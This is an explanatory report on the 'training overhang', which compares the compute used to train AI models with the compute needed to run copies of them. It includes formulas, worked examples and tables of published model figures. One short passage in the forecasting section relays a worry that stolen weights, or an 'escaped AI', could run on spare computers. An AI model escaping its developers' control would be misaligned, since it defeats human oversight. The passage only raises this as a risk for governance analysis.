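# Training overhang: the compute used to train an AI model compared with the compute needed to run it

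## What is the training overhang?

The training overhang is the gap between the compute used to train an AI model and the much smaller amount needed to run one copy of it. A developer that has just trained a large model still has the machines that trained it, and could use them to run a great many copies at once. Forecasters use the gap to estimate how much machine labour would be available soon after someone trains a model that can do human work.

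### Models, chips and units

Today's leading AI models are neural networks. A network contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for any given input. Language models, the kind that matters most here, read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word.

Training sets a model's parameters. Software runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its prediction of each token with the token that comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Inference means running the finished model, which produces output one token at a time while its parameters stay fixed. A copy is one running instance of the model, with its own input and output. If a chatbot is answering ten thousand people at once, ten thousand copies are running, all with the same parameters.

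FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures an amount of computing work in single steps of arithmetic, while FLOP/s measures how many of those steps a machine performs each second. The difference is like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both units. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that the order required companies to notify the government of any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and of any large computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

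The machines are AI chips, high-end data-centre processors that specialise in this sort of arithmetic. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a design that began in computer graphics. A training cluster is a large group of AI chips with connections fast enough for them to work as one machine.

### Large to train, small to run

Developers commonly train frontier models, the most capable of their time, on tens of thousands of GPUs, while running one copy takes only a few dozen, according to *Train Once, Deploy Many* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. Running a smaller model takes even fewer. A training run also occupies its cluster for months. Runs of more than a year are possible but unusual, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives competition between products as one reason to keep runs short.

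Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* puts the compute needed per token in training at about three times that in inference. Training a model takes far more compute than running a copy mainly because training involves far more tokens. By Epoch AI's figures, a modern language model trains on roughly ten trillion tokens, and a developer who wants to finish within months has to spread the work over thousands of chips. A copy answering a question may process a few thousand tokens, and it needs only enough chips to hold the model's parameters and generate text at a tolerable speed.

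Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, because its parameters are a file. Sastry and colleagues group trained models with data and algorithms as goods that are easy to share and are not used up when someone uses them. They contrast these with chips, which are physical objects that can be counted, tracked or withheld. So once a model exists, the supply of chips limits how many copies can run. By contrast, each additional engineer needs another twenty years of schooling.

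The overhang compares the compute used for one training run with the compute needed to run one copy of the model. It does not imply that inference is a small part of the world's computing. Sastry and colleagues judged that most AI compute already went to inference in 2024, because popular services run many copies for many users. Epoch AI worked through the example of OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. Generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on one, so a year of this output would take roughly as much compute as training a model on ten trillion tokens.

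### Three meanings of "overhang"

The word "overhang" entered the discussion of AI before anyone was training large language models, and it referred to surplus computing power that builds up before the right software exists. In October 2010, Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman gave a talk on what would happen if software turned out to be the bottleneck for AI. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), argues that the upheaval is likely to be slower and more predictable if AI arrives early than if it arrives late, because computers get cheaper every year that programmers spend looking for the right software. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, called the resulting surplus a "hardware overhang" in remarks that the blog post *Future technology: merger or trainwreck?* (2011) reprints. He expected the first AI to run on a computer "several orders of magnitude faster than needed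 for human level intelligence".

*Hardware overhang* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, gives the definition that people now cite most readily for this sense. A hardware overhang is a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Once there is one such system, there are probably a great many. AI Impacts adds that if the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, the first powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare for a time.

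*Computing Overhang*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a variant in which new algorithms suddenly make far better use of the computers people already own. It gives an example from production planning, where performance on one benchmark problem improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. A sudden improvement of that kind in AI would make an ordinary stock of computers ample.

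More recently, "overhang" has also come to mean the room for larger training runs that builds up while something holds developers back. If a government capped the size of training runs, chips would keep improving and money would keep accumulating, so the leading laboratories could jump to much larger runs as soon as the cap ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) proposes measuring this overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute, and gives reasons to doubt that the jump would be as large as people fear. Progress would speed up afterwards only if the cap ended suddenly (or laboratories evaded it) and the laboratories could then catch up with where they would otherwise have been. The second condition is more doubtful, because a run of 10^28 FLOP goes better for a team that did one of 10^27 a year earlier, and a pause also deprives developers of the revenue, tools and recruits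 that intermediate models would have brought them.

This report uses a third meaning of "overhang", which is that running a model takes much less compute than training it. A reader commented under the AI Impacts post that much of what people mean by overhang is inference, and guessed that GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 GPUs to train and about 8 to run. Those numbers are of the same general order as Epoch AI's. Someone replied on the AI Impacts page that "overhang" had been used this way, but thought the usage had become less common.

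*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a forum post from April 2024, opens by claiming that if a language model reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human ability in all areas), the hardware that trained it will be able to run millions of instances of it at once. The post calls this a compute overhang and cites the 2018 AI Impacts definition in support.

The citation is defensible, since a training cluster is hardware that exists by the time the software arrives, but the surplus has a different origin. Tallinn's overhang depended on timing, and there would have been none if the software had come early enough. A training overhang comes from the method, because nobody can obtain the trained model without first assembling far more computing power than one copy needs to run. This makes the AI Impacts alternative, a first system so expensive that it stays rare, much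 harder to produce, because each copy would have to use an enormous amount of compute.

Even a single text can mix these meanings. The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page titled *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*. It argues against a case for building AI as fast as possible, which Altman took up in 2023: if the smartest systems always need most of the world's hardware, no backlog can build up and no breakthrough can suddenly unleash thousands of such systems. One of the replies is that if the bottleneck is the compute to build AIs, an "overhang" of hardware will appear anyway once training is done. In this reply, the overhang is the chips that a training run sets free, whereas in the original argument it is a backlog from waiting.

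Zach Stein-Perlman's *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) reports no consensus among researchers on the meaning of "compute overhang" or "hardware overhang." When he asked friends what the term meant, they gave different answers, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thought this definition useless because good enough methods would need very little hardware, so a claim about hardware is meaningful only at a given level of algorithmic progress. He advised avoiding the term or defining it every time, but if the field had to settle on one definition, he preferred the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. One commenter listed seven things he used the term for, the last being the asymmetry between the compute needed to build an AI and the compute needed to run it. Another wanted separate terms for overhangs before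 and after AGI, with the later one referring to how much more intelligence better algorithms could get from the same compute.

"Training overhang" is not an established term for the gap. Writers who discuss it often say "compute overhang", sometimes "hardware overhang", and many don't name it at all. The word "training" does identify the source of the surplus compute.

### Why forecasters calculate it

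*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, explains most directly why this comparison matters. Once a model is ready, the chips that trained it can run many copies at once, and the number of copies affects the model's initial impact on the world. Ord calls this number a key parameter for AI governance. He cites an estimate of "millions" of copies from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Dividing the tens of thousands of training chips by the few dozen that hold one set of the model's parameters gives closer to a thousand. Part of the difference is that those few dozen chips can serve many copies at the same time, so the number of chips alone is a poor guide to the number of copies.

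Holden Karnofsky's often-repeated figure of "several hundred million copies" is a similar estimate. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* uses the calculation more cautiously, to get a rough lower bound. It assumes that about a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time of writing spend a year training one model, then calculates how many copies the same chips could run afterwards. Other forecasters focus mainly on copies that do one job. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), that job is AI research. A leading laboratory employs a few hundred researchers and engineers, and Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to multiply that number more than 100,000 times and speed up AI development.

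There is also an economic argument, which does not require human-level systems. Epoch AI reasons that a developer with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model and can also train a better model, so each copy gets more done. It writes output as proportional to I × T^c, where I is the compute spent on running the model (inference), T is the compute spent on training it, and c measures how well extra training substitutes for extra inference. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with wide uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both kinds of compute would quadruple output. This assumes that prices stay stable and that twice as many copies do twice as much work. Epoch AI also accepts that training and inference can replace each other only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

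The gap matters for security because it affects who could run a model. According to the reply on the AI Impacts page, a single training run could create a capability that nobody had before and that anyone with the model's weights could then use in bulk. A thief would need the weights and a modest number of chips. The reader who brought up GPT-4 also worried that limits on training runs would leave plenty of other computers on which an escaped AI could run.

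The same reply doubts that the size of the gap deserves much attention, because small changes in it would hardly alter anyone's decisions and the absolute cost of inference seems more important. This objection is reasonable, since an employer choosing between a person and a machine compares a wage with a price and ignores the cost of training. But the ratio helps forecasters estimate how many copies of a model could run, even before any price exists. Nobody knows how much hardware a future human-level model will need, but a cluster large enough to train it must exist when training ends, and the developer will own or rent it. A forecaster can therefore start from the training run alone, without first predicting the price of chips.

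## How is the ratio calculated?

To estimate how many copies of a model its training cluster could run, a forecaster needs three numbers: the amount of text the model trained on, the length of the training run and the speed at which each copy generates text. As a rule of thumb, training a model with N active parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and running it takes about 2N FLOP per token. Dividing the training compute by the compute per token gives the token ratio, about 3D, which is the number of tokens that the training compute could have generated.

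Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process a single token. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of parameters, so N is a fraction of the total and each token takes correspondingly less compute.

### Where the 6 and the 2 come from

To process a token, a language model turns it into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. This is called a forward pass, and inference consists only of forward passes. Almost all the arithmetic in a layer is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies numbers by parameters and adds up the products. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N active parameters uses 2N FLOP per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues,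 2020) counts the operations in a transformer, the design behind most language models, and arrives at 2N plus a term that grows with the length of the context. The paper leaves this term out of its training estimates because it was small for the models studied.

Training also needs a backward pass. After the model predicts a token, software works back from the last layer to the first to find how the error depends on each parameter. At every layer, it calculates how the error would change with the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them, and with the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer before. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, puts each of these calculations at about the same amount of compute as a forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N operations. Adding the forward pass's 2N gives about 6N per training token, or 6ND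 for D tokens.

The rule is approximate, but it works well for ordinary models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute budget as for an earlier model, Gopher, which they put at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The rule gives 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla. Researchers still use the rule. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a set of benchmarks for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, uses the same factors of 2 and 6 and adds a term for the length of the text.

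### From training compute to a number of copies

The token ratio divides the compute used to train a model by the compute needed to generate one token. This gives 6ND / 2N = 3D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Model size cancels because training compute and running compute both grow in proportion to it. The training compute could therefore generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, that is 4.2 trillion tokens.

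The ratio equals 3D only if all the training compute goes into ordinary passes over text. The general formula is C/2N, where C is the training compute, however the developer spent it. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* raises a possibility that would make the two differ, which is that learning to do long tasks might require far more compute per training example than learning to predict the next token. If each example takes as much compute as H ordinary tokens, training takes H times as much compute while running the model takes the same amount, so the token ratio is H times as large.

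To get from tokens to copies, let T be the length of the training run in seconds and v the number of tokens that one copy generates per second. The cluster performed 6ND operations in T seconds, so it runs at 6ND/T FLOP/s. One copy needs 2Nv FLOP/s. Dividing the cluster's speed by the copy's speed gives the number of copies that the cluster can run at once:

copies = 3D / (Tv)

A shorter training run allows more copies of the model to run afterward, because finishing the same training in half the time takes twice the chips. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. That alone would reduce the number of copies by the same factor each year. The growth may stop around 2027, when Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months, about the longest that makes economic sense.

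The value of v is harder to estimate. *Before smart AI* reported in 2023 that models generated 10 to 100 tokens per second, and tried 50 as a guess for well-optimised future models. A model's size does not determine its speed. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) found that a small model can take longer to respond than a larger one, depending on its shape. However, v affects only how the cluster's output is divided among copies. If each copy runs at half the speed, the cluster can run twice as many and still generates 3D/T tokens per second. Ord makes a similar point about models that need a hundred times as much inference per task. One can count a hundredth as many copies, or the same number working a hundred times more slowly, and the work done per day is the same.

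The units of the result depend on which quantities are divided. Dividing FLOP by FLOP per token gives a number of tokens, called the token ratio. Dividing the training compute, in FLOP, by the speed of one copy, in FLOP/s, gives the number of seconds that copy would have to run to use as much compute as its training did. Dividing FLOP/s by FLOP/s gives the number of copies. To convert any of these results into a number of workers, a forecaster has to choose a unit of work, such as the number of tokens that correspond to an hour of an engineer's time, which can't be derived from the training run.

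### How the ratio grows with training compute

The token ratio does not rise if developers build larger models but train them all on the same amount of text. This is close to what happened until 2022. Most of the large models that Hoffmann and colleagues surveyed were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Kaplan and colleagues had encouraged this practice by finding that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text.

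To check this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they held the training compute fixed and varied the size of the model. Very small models did badly because they had too few parameters, and very large ones did badly because the compute ran out before they had been trained on enough text. The best size was in between. As training compute increased, the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens both grew roughly with its square root. They attribute part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments' use of one training schedule for every model, which made short runs look less effective than they are.

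Compute-optimal training uses the best split between parameters and text for a given compute budget, and the usual rule is about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for a model's error shows why this ratio might stay the same at every scale. The error is E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model can remove. With a fixed budget, making N one per cent larger means making D about one per cent smaller. At the best split, the gain from the larger N equals the loss from the smaller D, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If α and β are equal, this becomes D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which doesn't depend on the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that 20 tokens per parameter corresponds to an α of about 0.35 and a B about 2.85 times A.

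The figure of 20 is less firm than this algebra might suggest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a calibration against real training runs that does not come cleanly out of the fitted formula. Hoffmann and colleagues' own fit gave a 40-billion-parameter model for Gopher's compute budget, or about 60 tokens per parameter. The best ratio also depends on the quality of the text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original result, cites later work in which better data lowered the ratio.

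An error in the number of tokens per parameter has a limited effect on the overhang. If a model trains on m tokens per parameter, then D = mN and C = 6mN², so the token ratio is 3 × √(mC/6). With m at 20, this is about 5.5 times the square root of the training compute. Tripling m to 60 would raise the ratio by a factor of only 1.7.

The exponent deserves more attention because forecasters extrapolate over many orders of magnitude. If D grows with the square root of compute, a hundredfold increase in training compute multiplies the token ratio by 10. The multiplier would be 12 with the highest of Hoffmann and colleagues' three estimates of the exponent, 0.54, and about 3.5 with Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of 0.27. The overhang grows with the size of the training run under all of these estimates, but how fast it grows is an experimental result that researchers have already revised once.

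### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends 10^24 FLOP on a compute-optimal run lasting 90 days. Solving 120N² = 10^24 gives a model with about 91 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model trains on 1.8 trillion tokens. The token ratio is three times the number of training tokens, or 5.5 trillion.

Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster could generate about 700,000 tokens per second, enough for 14,000 copies running at 50 tokens per second each. Dividing the cluster's 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s by the 9.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s that one copy needs gives the same answer. A single copy would take about 3,500 years to use as much compute as its training did.

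With the run length and the speed per copy unchanged, larger and smaller budgets give the following:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Token ratio | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 9.1 billion | 180 billion | 550 billion | 1,400 |
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 5.5 trillion | 14,000 |
| 10^26 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 55 trillion | 140,000 |
| 10^28 | 9.1 trillion | 180 trillion | 550 trillion | 1.4 million |

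Each row has 100 times the compute of the row above but only 10 times the copies, because the cluster is 100 times as fast and each copy of the larger model needs 10 times as much compute per token. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a compute-optimal model of one trillion parameters would take 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP and 21.2 trillion tokens, and their projections closely match these rows. The last row is far outside the range of their experiments, and it depends on a developer finding 180 trillion tokens worth training on.

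*Before smart AI* does the same calculation for a cluster with a peak speed of 10^21 FLOP/s that trains for a year. The result is a model with 11 trillion parameters, which the cluster can run at 23 million tokens per second, or roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. That is fewer copies than in the last row of the table, mainly because the training run lasts four times as long.

### Training beyond the compute-optimal point

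Compute-optimal training produces the best model for a given amount of training compute, without regard to the compute needed to run it. A developer who expects heavy use can reduce total compute by training a smaller model on more text. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates the reduction by fixing the model's quality and minimising the sum of training and inference compute. In one of its cases, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects the model to process 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime. Total compute would be lowest with a model of 13.6 billion parameters trained on 2.84 times as much text, which would use 28 per cent less than the compute-optimal model. Training would take about 29 per cent more compute, each token at inference would take 55 per cent less, and the token ratio would rise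 by the same factor as the text.

Using more training compute to save compute at inference only works if extra text keeps improving a small model. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found no point at which improvement stopped. But their models had at most 6 billion parameters, and only the smallest reached 10,000 tokens per parameter. The gains also came more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary runs had predicted. Epoch AI cites estimates that using up to 16 times the training compute can reduce inference compute by at most a factor of five. A model at that limit would have a token ratio about 80 times that of a compute-optimal model of the same quality.

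Among models whose parameters anyone can download, the amount of training text per active parameter has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI lists one of these models, DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024, at 400 tokens per active parameter, which is 20 times the ratio given by the usual rule.

At 400 tokens per parameter, the worked example's budget of 10^24 FLOP gives a model with 20 billion parameters, 8.2 trillion training tokens and 63,000 copies. But each copy would be weaker than the 91-billion-parameter model. A forecaster interested in the first model to reach some level of ability has to hold ability constant. In that case, training on more text per parameter requires a larger training run as well as giving more copies at the end of it.

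### Corrections

The copy formula depends on two assumptions that are not quite true: that an operation in training is interchangeable with one at inference, and that the developer runs exactly the model that came out of training.

Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that does useful work, is probably the largest reason to lower the result. *Before smart AI* assumes 50 per cent for both training and inference, so it cancels out. Utilisation is often lower in inference, because a chip generating text one token at a time can spend much of its time waiting for data from memory. The number of copies falls in proportion, so if the cluster ran at 40 per cent in training and 10 per cent in inference, the 14,000 copies in the example would become 3,500. The loss is smaller for copies that mostly read, since a model can process all the tokens of an input in parallel. Memory determines how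 far utilisation falls, and it also limits the number of copies directly.

Long contexts also lower the ratio. In attention, the model compares each token with the others in its context, so the work grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention adds a fraction n/(12d) to the basic 2N operations per token, where n is the number of tokens in the context and d is the width of the model, the length of the list of numbers that passes between layers. Chinchilla has a width of 8,192. For a model of that shape with standard attention, a context of 2,000 tokens adds 2 per cent to the compute per token, one of about 98,000 tokens doubles it, and one of a million multiplies it by 11. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that if a model keeps its proportions as it grows, the fraction shrinks with the cube root of N, so it roughly halves when the model becomes ten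 times as large. Long contexts lower the ratio only when they are longer than the texts used in training, because long training texts raise the training compute in the same way.

Lower numerical precision, by contrast, increases the number of copies a developer can run. On chips built for it, halving the bits used to store each number can roughly double the number of operations per second. *Before smart AI* notes that precision matters less at inference than in training, so a developer who trained with 16-bit numbers might run the model with 8-bit ones and get up to twice as many copies. Using 4-bit numbers might give four times as many, but with a greater risk of spoiling the output. A developer who already trains at low precision has less to gain.

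Distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, could raise the result by more. If the small model has a tenth of the parameters, the same cluster can run about ten times as many copies of it. It is uncertain how much of the larger model's ability the smaller one would keep. For pruning, a related method that removes parameters from a finished model, Epoch AI cites a saving of about one order of magnitude at most, and achieving it requires extra training. Epoch AI has also found that models small enough for consumer GPUs match the performance of frontier models within a year, though that also reflects all other improvements in methods in that time. Distillation takes time and compute, so the additional copies would not be available on the day the original model finished training.

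## What do known training runs show?

GPT-3's training compute could have generated about 0.9 trillion tokens. For large open-weight models of 2025 and 2026, whose parameters anyone can download, training compute could have generated between 30 and 100 trillion tokens. These figures are fairly reliable because the developers publish both the number of active parameters and the amount of training text. The companies with the strongest models usually publish neither, and outside estimates of those models' training compute or size can easily be several times too high or too low.

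### Models with published figures

The three oldest models in the table below are OpenAI's GPT-3, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), a comparison of 23 models, also reports that the Llama 3.1 family was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

The newer models are all mixtures of experts. Their figures come from the developers' reports: *Kimi K2* (2025), *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *GLM-5* (2026), *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The last two columns are 6ND and 3D.

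| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 0.9 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 47 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 44 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 47 trillion |
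| A.X K1 | 519 billion | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | 30 trillion |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 309 billion | 15 billion | 27 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 81 trillion |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 51 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 86 trillion |
| MiniMax-M2 | 230 billion | 9.8 billion | 29.2 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 88 trillion |
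| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 96 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 99 trillion |

Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 have nearly the same token ratio, although Llama took about twelve times as much compute to train. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Llama uses eleven times as many parameters for each token, but model size cancels out of the ratio. If the two training runs had lasted equally long, the two clusters could have run about the same number of copies of their own models.

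The newer models follow the same pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took nearly four times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but its token ratio is only 3 per cent higher. MiniMax-M2 used a quarter of GLM-5's compute and has a slightly higher ratio. A.X K1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash used similar amounts of compute, but their ratios differ by a factor of three. Among models of the same period, training compute is a poor guide to the token ratio, and the amount of text a model trained on is a better basis for forecasts.

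Model size alone is even less useful to a forecaster. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, more than three times the active parameters of Kimi K2. Training a model of that size on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the token ratio would still be 99 trillion.

All eight of the newer models have higher token ratios than the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give for their training compute, by factors ranging from about 4 for A.X K1 to about 12 for MiniMax-M2. Some of the excess comes from developers training small models for longer so that they take less compute to run, but the mixture-of-experts design also contributes. In the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov argues from published experiments that sparse models need more text per active parameter to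 be compute-optimal. A model with 8 times as many total as active parameters needs about three times as much text per active parameter as a dense model. With 30 times as many, it needs about six times as much, or 240 tokens per active parameter.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 33 times as many total parameters as active ones and was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter. That is 34 times what the usual rule recommends but less than three times Nesov's figure, so much of what looks like overtraining may be the best way to train a very sparse model. MiniMax-M2, at nearly 3,000 tokens per active parameter, is far above both figures.

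The table leaves out the compute for attention, so the real ratios are lower for copies working with very long contexts. Recent designs make this difference smaller by reducing attention compute. In MiMo-V2-Flash, five of every six attention layers are limited to a window of 128 tokens, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a later model with the same window. The GLM-5 team estimates that its selective form of attention cuts attention compute by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a context of a million tokens, the Pro model needs 27 per cent as much compute per token as DeepSeek-V3.2, even though it has more active parameters.

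### Estimating the training compute of closed models

Most of the best-known models are missing from the table because their developers keep the details secret. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists 81 models with an estimated training compute above 10^23 FLOP, and another 86 that might have passed that level but lacked confirmed training details.

The same dataset lists Falcon-180B, then the downloadable model with the most training compute, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This is roughly a fifth of GPT-4's training compute, which implies about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Rahman and colleagues expected the largest training runs to pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if their compute kept growing fourfold each year. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, is the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed that level. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that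 July, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

When a developer doesn't publish a model's size and training text, outsiders can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run in seconds, the peak speed of one chip and the utilisation. They may get the number of chips from a company's statements or from satellite images of its data centres. They usually assume a figure for utilisation, and Rahman and colleagues assumed 30 to 50 per cent when they estimated training costs.

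Runs with published details can be used to check this method. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and reported 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training, the main stage of training on text, or about 54 days. An H800 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP implies utilisation of about 35 per cent. Meta's roughly 31 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B imply about the same utilisation.

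But DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high. An outsider who knew this and assumed 40 per cent utilisation of the higher peak would have overestimated the training compute by a factor of 2.3. Even an estimate that uses the right number of chips and the right dates depends on knowing which peak the utilisation refers to.

The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model whose developers based their compute budget on about 70 days of training with 512 Nvidia B200 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so at 20 to 50 per cent utilisation the budget would be between 1.4 × 10^24 and 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The model has 33 billion active parameters, so its token ratio would be between 21 and 53 trillion.

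The number of chips is of little use for estimating training compute without the length of the run. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* states that the French company trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, these could perform about 10^23 FLOP a day, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP in one month and 1.2 × 10^25 in four.

For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the model. It estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and lasted 90 to 165 days. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. At 40 per cent utilisation, the two low figures give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the two high figures give 5.6 × 10^26. The chip count and duration are unlikely to be both low or both high, so the probable range is somewhat narrower,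 though uncertainty about utilisation widens it again.

### Estimating active parameters

To calculate a token ratio from training compute, a forecaster also needs the number of active parameters, and for closed models the evidence on this is even less direct. One clue is the price per input token. The compute needed to read a token is proportional to the number of active parameters, so if two models have the same profit margin and run on similar chips, the one with twice the price probably has about twice as many active parameters. This comparison gives only relative sizes, and a company can change its margin at any time.

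The speed at which a model generates tokens limits how large the whole model can be, because the chips have to read the parameters they need from memory to generate tokens. Techniques that produce several tokens in one pass through the model loosen this limit. The limit also depends on how many chips share the work, which outsiders rarely know.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Two of its other estimates provide a rough check. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's inference chips performed about 10^25 FLOP a day in 2025 and, separately, used the number of ChatGPT messages to estimate that GPT-5 handled about 20 trillion tokens a day. Dividing the daily compute by the daily tokens gives 500 billion FLOP per token, or 250 billion active parameters. This is within the range, but the check is weak because the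 daily compute figure is based on an assumed utilisation of anywhere from 5 to 30 per cent.

If estimates of a model's active parameters span a sixfold range, so does the token ratio. For a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, the ratio would be 170 trillion with 300 billion active parameters and 1,000 trillion with 50 billion. The second case requires 330 trillion tokens of training text, ten times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on, unless much of the compute went to something other than ordinary training on text. The estimates of training compute and active parameters therefore constrain each other. For a closed model, it may be safer to estimate the amount of training text directly than to divide an uncertain compute figure by an uncertain parameter count.

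In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 have about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP of training compute and 1.3 trillion active parameters. He thinks this probably describes Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model, and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The token ratio would be 500 trillion, with about 170 trillion training tokens.

He calculates the largest model that a few racks of chips can read from memory fast enough to deliver up to 80 tokens per second, and gets about 10 trillion total parameters for 2026. He assumes that one in eight is active. Prices fit this reasonably well. Mythos 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 costs $5, and if both models are compute-optimal, four times the training compute would give twice the active parameters. But the prices only support the relative size of the two models, and all the other numbers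 would change if Anthropic had chosen a sparser design.

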